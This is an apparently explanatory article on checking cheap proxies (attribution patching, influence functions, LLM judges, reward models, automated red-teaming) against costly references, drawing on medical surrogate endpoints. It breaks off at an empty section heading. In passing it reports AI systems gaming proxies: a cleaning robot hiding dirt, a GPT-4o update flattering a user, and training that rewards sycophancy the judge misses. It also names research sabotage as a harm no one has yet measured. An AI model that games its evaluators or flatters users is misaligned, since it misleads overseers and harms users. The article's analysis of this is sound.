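# Validating cheap proxies against expensive references in alignment research

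## What are cheap proxies and expensive references, and why does alignment research depend on them?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and to check whether they do. The measurements researchers most want are often too slow or too expensive to make more than a few times. For instance, to learn what one document contributed to a model's behaviour, they would have to train the whole model again with and without it. Instead, they choose a cheaper measurement, compare it with the expensive one on a sample of cases, and rely on it everywhere else if the two agree well enough.

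*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, illustrated the difficulty with an office-cleaning robot. Its real objective is how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. That inspection takes too long to repeat after every training attempt, so the robot has to learn from quicker signals, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and it can do well on both by hiding the mess under the rug.

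### Proxy, reference, validation set and target setting

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot flatters users when it should correct them, which researchers call sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o led the model to applaud a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet.

The company has 100,000 conversations from the past month. Trained raters could read every one and mark the chatbot's reply as sycophantic or sound. Their marks are the *reference*, the expensive measurement that the company would use for every conversation if it could afford to. Many papers call this the gold standard. A second AI model could mark the same replies in an afternoon. Its marks are the *proxy*, a cheap substitute for the reference. The latest edition of Lambert's textbook puts the price of a single human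 preference label in 2026 at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of an AI label at less than a cent. At those prices, marking all the replies would cost the company at least $100,000 with raters and less than $1,000 with the model.

The company therefore pays its raters to read 500 conversations and runs the model on the same 500. These are the *validation set*, the cases where both measurements exist and can be compared. The *target setting* is the cases, models or conditions in which the company will use the proxy with no reference to check it. Here it starts as the other 99,500 conversations, but in practice it soon expands to include next month's conversations, and then those of the chatbot's next version, which did not exist when the raters did their work.

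Choosing the 500 is difficult. If 2% of replies are sycophantic, a random 500 will contain about ten of them, too few to measure how well the model recognises sycophancy. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which describes an AI judge built to reproduce expert decisions, over-samples rare categories. This makes the comparison more reliable, but the validation set's mix of cases no longer matches the target setting. The project also checks how well its experts agree with one another before it tests the judge, and senior colleagues rewrite the standards where agreement is too low.

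*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, checks its AI judge against human ratings because sycophancy has no objective definition. Human ratings like these are the best reference available, but they contain errors too.

### Language models and how people train them

A language model is a neural network that reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and computes a probability for every possible next token. One such computation from input to output is a *forward pass*. During a forward pass, the network produces many intermediate numbers, its *activations*, in one layer after another. A neuron is a unit that produces one of these numbers at each token. The activations depend on the text and on the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training relies on *gradients*, which measure how much the output would change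 if a number inside the network changed slightly. A single backward pass yields the gradients for all those numbers and takes about as much computation as two forward passes, an efficiency that several cheap proxies exploit.

A network that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant. Lambert describes the classic remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as three steps. Developers train the model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a numerical score r. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

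P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the scores are equal, both answers are equally likely to be preferred, and if A scores 2 points higher, it should be preferred in about 88% of comparisons. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

### Five pairs of measurements

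*Activation patching* measures how much one internal part of a model matters to a particular behaviour. For example, a researcher runs the model on a prompt that says the city is Barcelona and asks for the country, replaces one activation with its value from a run where the city was Beijing, and records how much less probable "Spain" becomes. Testing each activation takes a separate forward pass. *Attribution patching* is a proxy that estimates all of these effects from just two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying the change in each activation by its gradient.

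Exhaustive patching, which needs a separate forward pass for each neuron activation, is out of reach for large models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 32,768 neurons in each layer. A prompt of 1,024 tokens therefore produces 80 × 32,768 × 1,024 neuron activations, or about 2.7 billion, a figure *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum et al., 2024) uses to illustrate the problem. Patching them all would mean processing about 2.7 trillion tokens for one prompt, while Chinchilla's entire training took 1.4 trillion. A training token takes about three times as much computation because it also needs a backward pass, so patching one prompt would use roughly two thirds of the computation that produced the model. Reusing whatever a patch leaves unchanged might save three quarters of that, but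 repeating the experiment on a hundred prompts would more than cancel the saving. Attribution patching, by comparison, takes about as much computation as four forward passes.

Attribution patching is much faster than ordinary patching, even in a small model. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda calculates that for GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, patching each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) at each position takes 120,000 forward passes, and that attribution patching is about 30,000 times as fast.

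*Influence estimates* predict how a model's parameters, and hence its outputs, would change if a given sequence of text were added to its training set. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model, which takes a training run for every sequence or group of sequences in question. Influence functions instead estimate the answer from the existing model's gradients, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied them to models of up to 52 billion parameters. Retraining, the reference method, requires a lot of computing power even on a small scale. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled test of influence functions, used small models and at most 5.6 billion tokens of training data (Chinchilla's training set is 250 times as large), and limits on computing power still kept it to a single random seed.

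*LLM judges* are language models that score or compare outputs in place of human raters, like the sycophancy detector in the example. How much money they save depends on whom they replace. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid about 8 cents per human label for hate speech in TikTok comments and a tenth of a cent per label from GPT-5.2. Experts cost much more. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers spent 242 hours making about 3,000 judgments of legal work. Their time was worth an estimated $48,500, or about $16 per judgment. An oncologist's labelling can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026).

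*Reward models* predict which answer people would prefer, and the reference is people's actual preferences. Researchers can ask people about a fixed collection of answers, but this is impractical during a training run, because the model keeps writing new answers and each needs a score before the run can continue. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, predicts that human oversight will remain too expensive to apply to every action of a very powerful model, especially in deployment. It therefore proposes leaving most of the oversight to cheaper AI judges, though it acknowledges that they will be less accurate than people and usually weaker than the systems they oversee.

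*Red-teaming* means trying to make a model fail in order to find its weaknesses. Skilled attackers may need days or weeks to test one model, and they have to start again when the next version appears. An automated system can write thousands of attacks for only the cost of computation, and another model usually judges which ones worked. This method then relies on two proxies, one for the attackers' ingenuity and one for the judgment of whether an attack succeeded.

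Price alone would explain why researchers use these proxies, and the price gap is growing. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a preference label cost 67 cents from a person and 6 cents from an AI, a factor of eleven. Lambert's figures for 2026 imply a factor of more than a hundred. Human labour costs roughly what it did, while models get better and cheaper and produce far more output to check. As the volume of indirect measurement grows, direct human measurement makes up a shrinking share of the total, but the proxies still depend on it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says that AI oversight still "bottoms out in human judgement", because human judgement informs both the training methods and the data filters.

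### What a proxy is for

How good a proxy has to be, and in what respect, depends on what it is used for. Suppose the sycophancy judge catches 80% of sycophantic replies and wrongly flags 5% of non-sycophantic ones, and that 2% of the 100,000 replies are sycophantic. It will flag 1,600 of the 2,000 sycophantic replies and 4,900 of the 98,000 others, for a total of 6,500.

The judge is useful for screening. The raters read 6,500 conversations instead of 100,000 and discard the false alarms as they go, but they cannot recover the 400 sycophantic replies that the judge missed. Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching in the same way, ranking activations by their estimated effect and then actually patching the top ones. They also conclude that checking reveals the false positives, but that finding the false negatives would require checking everything. A screen can be useful even if its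 estimates of size are very inaccurate, as long as it misses little.

A judge can *rank* systems correctly even when its estimates are wrong, provided its error rates are the same for each system. Suppose a rival version of the chatbot is sycophantic in 4% of replies. With the same error rates for both versions, the judge flags 8% of the rival's replies and 6.5% of the original's, which puts them in the right order although both figures are far too high. But if the original, which is the better version, wrote in a warmer tone, and the judge therefore wrongly flagged 8% of its sound replies instead of 5%, its score would rise to 9.4% and it would rank below the rival. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a team at Meta that needed to know how experiments affected customers' non-payment, which takes more than 60 days to show. After comparing a predictive model with the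 eventual outcomes of 22 experiments, the team adopted a policy of relying on the model for whether an effect was positive, but not for how large it was.

A company that wants to publish the rate of sycophancy is *estimating a level*, and here the judge's 6.5% is simply wrong. More conversations will not help: random errors average out over many cases and systematic ones do not. Lambert offers the rule of thumb that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, and AI labels the reverse, which makes AI labels treacherous for this purpose in particular. The bias is correctable if one knows its size. With the error rates above,

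flagged share = 0.05 + 0.75 × true share

and a flagged share of 6.5% gives back the true 2%. Such a conversion from proxy scores to expected reference values is called calibration. It needs cases that represent the target setting, and so does the reference. In another of Darmon and colleagues' cases, expert reviewers at Meta had labelled about 42,000 accounts on a messaging platform, and the raw share of scams among them was 31.9%. The accounts came from a review queue full of already flagged content. Re-weighted to resemble the platform as a whole, the same expert labels gave 3.0% (Meta altered the published figures somewhat for confidentiality, but kept their proportions).

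The most demanding use of a proxy is as a *training target*. If the company now trains its chatbot to avoid the judge's flags, it changes the replies that the judge has to assess. Training favours both honest replies and the kind of sycophancy that the judge misses, because neither is flagged. Lambert distinguishes the resulting failure, over-optimisation, from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model gets better at avoiding the judge's flags even on new examples, but that is not quite the goal. A training target therefore has to remain accurate on outputs that nobody had seen during validation, and that training selected partly because the proxy misjudges them.

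### From the validation set to the target setting

In all four uses, the company relies on two numbers, 80% and 5%, that it can only have learned from the validation set. Suppose that next month's users raise different subjects and the judge's false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 4%, a change the company could not have foreseen from the 500 conversations in that set. This slightly improves screening but makes the published rate badly wrong. The judge now flags 5.5% of replies, the old correction turns that into 0.7%, and the company reports about a third of the true level.

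Darmon and colleagues trace the bias of proxy estimates to measurement error and distribution shift. Measurement error is the proxy's failure to match the reference case by case, and researchers can observe it directly in a validation set. Distribution shift is a difference between the setting that supplied the paired measurements and the one where the proxy is used. To assess its effect, researchers need a validation set that spans several settings, or some other reason to expect the relationship between proxy and reference to hold. Medical researchers have debated the same problem since the 1980s for surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements that stand in for outcomes such as survival. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* made "learning the conditions under which those proxies are valid" part of the task for AI. For all five pairs, the question is what must be true for agreement on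 the validation set to justify trust in the target setting.

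## What does an agreement figure show, and what does it leave out?

Researchers usually summarise a validation set in one or two numbers, such as 85% agreement, a kappa of 0.7 or a correlation of 0.9. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, surveyed 24 recent papers and found that they rarely state the choices behind such numbers, for instance how to count ties or cases where the judge gives no verdict. Those choices affect the result, and so does the mix of cases, so the same judge can look excellent on one validation set and mediocre on another.

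### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases to which proxy and reference give the same label. The trouble is that two raters who ignore the cases altogether will still agree often if both favour the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

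Suppose a judge and a human rater agree on 85% of replies. If each labels half the replies harmful, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. If each instead labels 90% harmless, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa drops to 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17.

Statisticians call this drop the kappa paradox, but here it reflects a real weakness. Out of 1,000 replies, the judge and the rater each label 100 harmful, and they disagree about 150. Each must therefore have labelled 75 replies harmful that the other did not, which leaves only 25 that both label harmful. The judge has missed three quarters of the replies the rater considers harmful. If harmful and harmless labels were equally common, the same 85% agreement would mean missing 75 harmful replies out of 500.

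Kappa also depends on how common the behaviour is, even when the judge stays the same. The chatbot company's judge has an 80% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. On a validation set where half the replies are sycophantic, it agrees with the raters 87.5% of the time and has a kappa of 0.75. In real traffic, where 2% are sycophantic, raw agreement rises to 94.7% and kappa falls to 0.36. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with the raters on 98% of that traffic, with a kappa of zero. Most of the behaviours that worry alignment researchers are rare, so high raw agreement on ordinary traffic is almost no evidence that a judge can detect them, and a high kappa on a balanced sample overstates how reliable its flags will be in use.

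Reporting more statistics often adds no information. Rao and Callison-Burch show that when there are only two labels, five popular measures (Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient) all give the same number, so a paper that reports three of them has one piece of evidence. Kappa differs from that number only if the judge uses a label more or less often than the raters do. The sycophancy judge flags 6.5% of real traffic and the raters flag 2%, so its correlation (0.43) differs from its kappa (0.36).

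Neither raw agreement nor any of these measures separates misses from false alarms. If the sycophancy judge's labels were swapped with the raters', its 400 misses and 4,900 false alarms would become 4,900 misses and 400 false alarms, and every measure would stay the same. But a judge with 4,900 misses would be far worse for screening. Only the four underlying counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections) show the difference, and reporting them takes no extra work.

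Some judges may also answer "cannot assess". If researchers drop those cases, the agreement figure covers only the replies on which both judge and rater gave a verdict, which are probably the easier ones. If researchers count those cases as harmless, a judge that answers "cannot assess" when unsure scores the same as one that answers "harmless" whenever it is unsure.

### Scores, ranks and errors

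Many proxies produce scores instead of labels. Suppose that raters give four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8 points out of ten, and that a judge gives the same answers 4, 6, 8 and 10. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, is a perfect 1. So is any rank correlation, which depends only on the order. Yet the judge scores every answer two points too high. Suppose a second judge gives the answers 8, 6, 4 and 2. Its mean error is zero because the overestimates and underestimates cancel, but it ranks the answers in reverse order.

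The root-mean-square error, which squares the errors before averaging them, reflects both failures but does not distinguish between them, and they need different remedies. Darmon and colleagues therefore check average bias, typical error, agreement in absolute value, calibration and ranking separately. One can subtract a constant bias and refit a distorted scale, but a proxy that ranks cases badly must be replaced because no later adjustment will fix it.

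Correlation also depends on how much the cases differ in true quality. If a judge's random errors have a variance of 1 and the true quality of the answers has a variance of 9, the squared correlation between the judge's scores and true quality is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. If the company then uses the same judge to compare answers from two nearly identical versions of its chatbot, the true quality of those answers might have a variance of only 0.25. The squared correlation would then fall to 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, even though the variance of the judge's errors is still 1.

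### The heart drugs and the surrogate paradox

All these statistics describe a fixed collection of cases, but the decision is often about a change, such as whether a new version of the chatbot that scores better on the proxy is really better. Medical researchers learned through serious mistakes that agreement across fixed cases does not show that a change that improves the proxy also improves the outcome it stands for.

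Patients who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack have a higher risk of sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, and doctors in the United States were giving them to more than a quarter of a million patients a year. The *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) compared the drugs with a placebo, only in patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. Judged by that proxy, the treatment worked for everyone. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to control, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Non-fatal events such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so tracking them would not have revealed the danger either.

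Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, had proposed a formal standard for such substitutes. A test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it changes the true outcome. In practice, this requires the surrogate to predict the outcome, and the treatment to reveal nothing more about the outcome once one knows the surrogate:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

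The treatment has to affect the outcome only through the surrogate. The heart drugs evidently also had a fatal effect that counting extra heartbeats did not detect.

A surrogate is therefore valid only for particular treatments. Prentice notes that blood pressure might serve for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but hardly for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol, even if the outcome is heart disease for both. The criterion is also hard to meet. In trials of breast cancer screening, researchers might use diagnoses of advanced cancer as a surrogate for deaths, but the definition of "advanced" has to meet two conflicting requirements. It must be broad enough that women outside it face almost no risk of dying from the disease, and narrow enough that women inside it face the same risk whether or not they were screened.

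Researchers continued to defend surrogates by citing correlations. Fleming and DeMets responded in 1996 that "A correlate does not a surrogate make", a line that Fleming and Powers (2012) repeat and illustrate in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*. A surrogate can correlate with an outcome merely because the two share a cause. Pregnant women with HIV are less likely to infect their babies if their count of CD4 immune cells is high, but only because both depend on the amount of virus in the blood, so a drug that raised only the cell count would not protect the babies. A treatment can also work by a route that the surrogate doesn't measure. In a rare immune disorder, interferon cut serious infections by 70% without any detectable effect on the laboratory measures of bacterial killing that researchers had considered using as surrogates.

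Their most instructive case is a trial that gave 1,233 patients with kidney failure either a high or a standard dose of a drug to raise the percentage of red cells in their blood. In both groups, patients with a higher percentage fared better, and across the trial a percentage ten points higher went with a 30% lower risk of death. But patients in the high-dose group had 30% more deaths and heart attacks than those in the standard-dose group, so relying on the correlation to choose between the doses would have favored the worse one. Similarly, an LLM judge could agree closely with raters on both an old and a new chatbot's replies, yet give the higher average score to the version that people find worse.

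Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named the extreme form of this the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that it can happen even with surrogates that satisfy several of the formal criteria statisticians had proposed. This is possible because the treatment may improve the surrogate only on average. Suppose that less flattery always helps users. An update removes flattery from 300 casual conversations, making each 1 point more useful, and adds it to 100 conversations about health, making each 5 points less useful. Flattery decreases overall, but total usefulness falls by 200 points.

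Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, proposed to settle the matter by looking at many trials together. They pointed out that no single trial can confirm Prentice's criterion, because failing to detect a leftover effect of treatment does not prove that there is none. An earlier alternative, the "proportion" of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains, came out at 134% in their own cancer data. In its place they recommended two squared correlations. The *individual-level* one measures how closely surrogate and outcome go together among patients, after allowing for the treatment and the trial. The *trial-level* one measures how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome from one trial to the next:

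R²(trial) = Cov(effect on surrogate, effect on outcome)² / [Var(effect on surrogate) × Var(effect on outcome)]

In four trials of advanced ovarian cancer, the time until the disease progressed was an excellent surrogate for survival, with agreement of 0.94 at the trial level and 0.89 at the individual level. The two largest trials were split by treatment centre to obtain 50 small experiments. In patients with macular degeneration, eyesight after six months was a poor surrogate for eyesight after a year, at 0.69 and 0.48. Even the cancer surrogate saved little time, because most of the patients died within a year of progression.

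A surrogate's success with one class of drugs does not guarantee success with another. For checkpoint inhibitors, a newer type of cancer drug, *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* reports a correlation of only 0.42 between effects on one such intermediate endpoint and effects on survival, with an uncertainty range of 0.04 to 0.81. Blood pressure is probably the best-validated surrogate, with evidence from trials of about 500,000 patients in total, analysed drug class by drug class. Even so, Fleming and Powers report that a drug's effect on blood pressure predicts its effect on strokes very well, on heart attacks less well and on heart failure poorly.

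### Four levels of validity

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the trial-level idea to AI products. A team that has changed a prompt or swapped a model can score the new version offline in an afternoon, often with an LLM judge. The expensive alternative is an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random share of users and compares the outcomes. Schultzberg distinguishes four things people mean when they call an offline score valid. The claims in the last column are alignment examples.

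| Level | What researchers compare | A claim that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Judge's and raters' labels for the same outputs | "These are the sycophantic replies in last month's logs" |
| Cross-system | Scores and human preferences for different models | "Model A flatters users less than model B" |
| Unit | Proxy and outcome for the same user within one experiment | "The update helped users because it reduced flattery" |
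| Trial | Changes in proxy and changes in outcome across many interventions | "This update lowers the judge's count, so it will reduce real flattery" |

Most validation work provides evidence at the output or cross-system level, but deciding whether to release a change requires evidence at the trial level. Unit-level validity (Prentice's criterion) can't substitute for trial-level validity, because Schultzberg proves with two small constructions that neither implies the other.

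Prentice's criterion can hold for every update in a series even though the size of the score gain doesn't predict whether users gain or lose. This happens if each update affects users only through the score and raises it by 1 or 2 points, but the value of a point varies between updates so that the outcome changes by +1 or −1 at random, whatever the size of the score gain. The criterion can also fail when score gains predict outcome gains perfectly. If updates always move the score and the outcome by the same amount but by separate routes, knowing which version users had still helps predict their outcomes, even among users with identical scores.

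Cross-system evidence can also mislead by pooling different kinds of change. Suppose one kind of update tends to raise both the score and the outcome, another tends to lower both, and the score predicts nothing within either kind. In Schultzberg's example, pooling the two gives a squared correlation of 0.81. Comparisons across models are the extreme case. A benchmark may rank a weak, a middling and a strong model as people do because the gaps between them are so large, yet fail to predict how people would judge a small change to one of them.

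#### How noise shrinks a correlation

Estimating trial-level validity is awkward because both sides of the comparison are noisy. Schultzberg's running example is a customer-support agent. From one update to the next, the true effect on the offline score has a variance of 4, and measurement error adds a variance of 1, so 4/5 or 0.8 of the observed variance is real. The true effect on resolved tickets has a variance of 0.09 and the A/B tests add an error variance of the same size, so 0.5 is real. If the true effects have a squared correlation of 0.6, the team will observe

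0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

and may throw away a useful proxy. The same shrinkage affects any correlation between two noisy measurements, including that between an LLM judge and a single inconsistent rater.

The team knows the standard errors of its own measurements, so it can subtract the noise. In simulations with 200 past updates, this removed most of the bias, but when the true squared correlation was 0.5 and the noise was as large as the signal, the corrected estimate was still typically off by about 0.17. The correction also goes wrong if the two errors are related, for example because the judge scores the same sessions that the A/B test measures. When the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the corrected estimate was 0.98 for a true value of 0.60.

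Subtracting noise does not correct for a judge that is less accurate on one version than on the other, like the one misled by a warmer tone. In Schultzberg's example, the judge recognises 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, so a real improvement of 2 percentage points appears as a decline of 0.25 points. A team needs human labels on a sample from both versions to detect this, but often has them only for the old one.

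#### Ship, test or kill

With these quantities, a team can calculate how likely an update is to do users no good, given its observed score gain x. It ships the update if that probability is at most some limit, say 10%, kills it if the probability of a real benefit is at most 10%, and otherwise runs the A/B test. On the assumption that effects follow a normal distribution, the expected effect on the outcome is

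m(x) = mean outcome effect + slope × (x − mean score effect)

In the support-agent example, the average update raises the score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05. Each additional point of score gain predicts a further 0.093 gain in the outcome, and the true effects scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216. To keep the risk of shipping a harmful update at or below 10%, the team needs a predicted effect at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.277, which corresponds to a score gain of at least 2.94 points. It rejects any update with a score change below −3.02 and tests the rest. With a respectable squared correlation of 0.6, the team ships 14% of updates and rejects 6% without a test, so four out of five still need one. At 0.3, it can ship fewer than 3% without a test.

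The rule is reliable only if the next update resembles the earlier ones, an assumption Schultzberg calls the strongest in the paper. When a fifth of the simulated updates came from a hidden group with a weaker link between score and outcome, 26% of the shipped updates failed to help users, though the rule should have kept that share to at most 10%. The estimated squared correlation was nearly right in that simulation and did not reveal the problem.

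Using the rule also stops a team from collecting the evidence needed to check it. Updates with large score gains now ship without an A/B test, so nobody measures their effects, and these are the cases where a team optimising for the score would first run into its flaws. Schultzberg simulated such a failure, in which outcomes began to decline once the true gain on the eval passed 2 points. About 31% of the shipped updates then brought no benefit or did harm, and monitoring the remaining A/B tests revealed the problem in 1.7% of the runs. The remedy is to keep testing a random share of the updates that the rule would have shipped.

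Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from the archive of headline experiments run by the media site Upworthy. The offline score was GPT-4o-mini's rating of how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the squared correlation was 0.023 after correction for noise. Real differences accounted for 93% of the observed variance in the scores and 74% of that in the clicks, so noise does not explain the low correlation. The method required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to ship a change without an A/B test, so every change would have needed a test. The result shows that a precisely measured proxy can carry almost no information about the outcome. It is weak evidence about LLM judges in general, because this judge rated clarity, and a clear headline may well give readers less reason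 to click. So far, only simulations have shown the method safely replacing a test.

### Which level an alignment claim needs

Output-level agreement is enough for screening if researchers report misses and false alarms at a realistic rate of harm. Claims about which of several models is safest need cross-system evidence. The claims that matter most in alignment are about the effects of changes, such as that a new training method has made a model more honest or that a patch has made it harder to attack. These claims need trial-level validity. Using a reward model in training also needs it, since every training run is an intervention that developers choose because it raises the proxy.

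Each activation patch or retraining run is itself a small experiment, so researchers who compare estimated effects with measured ones are already working at the trial level, though only for the kind of intervention and the model they have tested. Validation is weaker for LLM judges, reward models and automated red-teaming, because they are usually validated on individual outputs and then used to decide between versions.

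Alignment researchers can run a check that Schultzberg considers out of reach for ordinary product tests, where the judge scores answers to test questions but the outcome concerns real users. In alignment research, a judge and a human rater can score the same reply. A researcher can therefore take replies from the old and new models that the judge scored equally, and see whether people also rate them equally. If people consistently prefer one model's replies, Prentice's criterion has failed and the judge is biased toward the other model. If they don't, the judge passes the check for this update, but it could still be biased on the next one.

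Trial-level evidence requires, above all, many interventions. Ten thousand labelled replies from before and after a single update let a developer measure that update's effect precisely, but they provide only one data point on whether gains on the proxy predict real gains. Few developers have close to the 200 comparable updates in Schultzberg's simulations; the team at Meta that adopted a proxy for customers' non-payment had 22. For harms that have not happened yet, such as a model successfully sabotaging its developers' research, nobody has measured even one intervention against the real outcome. The case for a proxy must then rest on an understanding of how it works and what it could miss, and Fleming and Powers conclude that medical researchers have rarely understood a disease and its treatment well enough for that.

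## How well does attribution patching approximate activation patching?

Attribution patching is easier to validate than most proxies because its reference, activation patching, needs no human raters and gives nearly the same result when run twice on the same prompt. Researchers know a good deal about where attribution patching's estimates go wrong, but less about how far accurate estimates for single components explain what those components do together.

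### The two formulas

Let a be a component's activation on the original prompt (the one about Barcelona), a + d its activation on the contrasting prompt (about Beijing), and M a number that summarises the output, such as the log-probability of "Spain". Activation patching measures

true effect = M(a + d) − M(a)

Attribution patching relies on the gradient of M at the starting point instead:

estimated effect = ∇M(a) · d

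If the activation is a single number, the attribution patching estimate is slope times distance. If it is a vector, the estimate is the sum of these products over its entries. The estimate would be exact if M changed linearly as the activation moved from a to a + d.

Attention is one place where it does not. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. With only two tokens, the weight on the first is w = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s is the first token's score minus the second's. Suppose that s is 8 on the original prompt and −2 on the contrasting one, so that d = −10, and that M = 5w. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.119, but at s = 8 the slope of w is only 0.000335:

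true effect = 5 × (0.119 − 0.9997) = −4.40

estimated effect = 5 × 0.000335 × (−10) = −0.017

The estimate is about 260 times too small because the softmax is *saturated* at s = 8. A small change in the score there hardly alters the weight, so the gradient does not reflect the steep drop further along. The reverse patch starts at s = −2, where the slope is much steeper, and its estimate of 5.25 is reasonably close to the true 4.40.

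Attribution patching makes a straight-line estimate, so it should work best for small changes. Nanda found this pattern in early tests on GPT-2 Small using indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". The estimates were accurate for the outputs of individual attention heads but poor for the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output), because replacing that total changes almost everything the later layers receive.

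### Two kinds of false negative

Kramár and colleagues made the first systematic comparison in 2024, on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They patched components in decreasing order of estimated effect. This removes false positives, so they focused on false negatives and found two common causes.

Saturation like that in the example mainly affects queries and keys, the vectors an attention head compares to compute its scores. Recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it fixes this. In the example, this gives 5 × (−0.880) = −4.40, which is exact because M is linear in the weight. Doing this for all the queries and keys in a model takes less computation than two forward passes.

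The second cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a true total of 1. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −9.9, an error of only 10%, the estimated total is 0.1 and the component drops far down the ranking. Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. If the indirect effect in the example runs through just one layer of a 24-layer model, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, and the average rises from 0.1 to about 0.5. This is still too low, but it makes researchers more likely to select the component for activation patching.

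The evidence for cancellation is suggestive. Among neurons with any direct effect on the output, the direct effect was typically 0.77 times the total effect. Of the three neurons that GradDrop helped most, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as cancellation would predict, but the third had no direct effect.

Kramár and colleagues called the repaired method AtP\* and scored each method by how many forward passes it took to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, such as patching components in blocks, and AtP\* did better still. Both versions were only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated snippets of text. The repairs are not always worth the extra compute. GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellations differ from prompt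 to prompt, and the team recommends the plain method for neurons in that case.

To bound the effects AtP\* might still have missed, the team set aside the 1,024 components with the largest estimates and patched random subsets of the rest, many components at a time. For each component, they compared the average effect of the subsets that contained it with that of the subsets that did not. If effects roughly add up, the difference estimates the component's own effect. A statistical test then gives an upper bound on the effect of any remaining component at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%. In one demonstration, the bound quickly settled near the largest effect that AtP\* had missed.

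The test reveals false negatives without exhaustive patching, but it assumes that effects add up. It also bounds only effects as activation patching defines them, and a component with a working backup may have no measurable effect when patched alone.

Kramár and colleagues assessed how well the methods ranked components and left open how accurate the estimated sizes were.

### Curvature in the rest of the network

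Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, took up that question in five families of language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They started from the standard expansion of a curved function:

true effect − estimated effect = ½ dᵀHd + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. The term dᵀHd measures how fast the gradient changes in the direction of the patch. The remainder shrinks faster than this term as patches get smaller.

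How wrong an estimate is depends mainly on what later layers do with the change, rather than on the curvature of the patched component's own activation function. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Researchers can calculate a correction from the local curvature with a known formula and little compute, but applying it to neurons produced errors of more than 750%, far worse than no correction.

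#### A second-order correction

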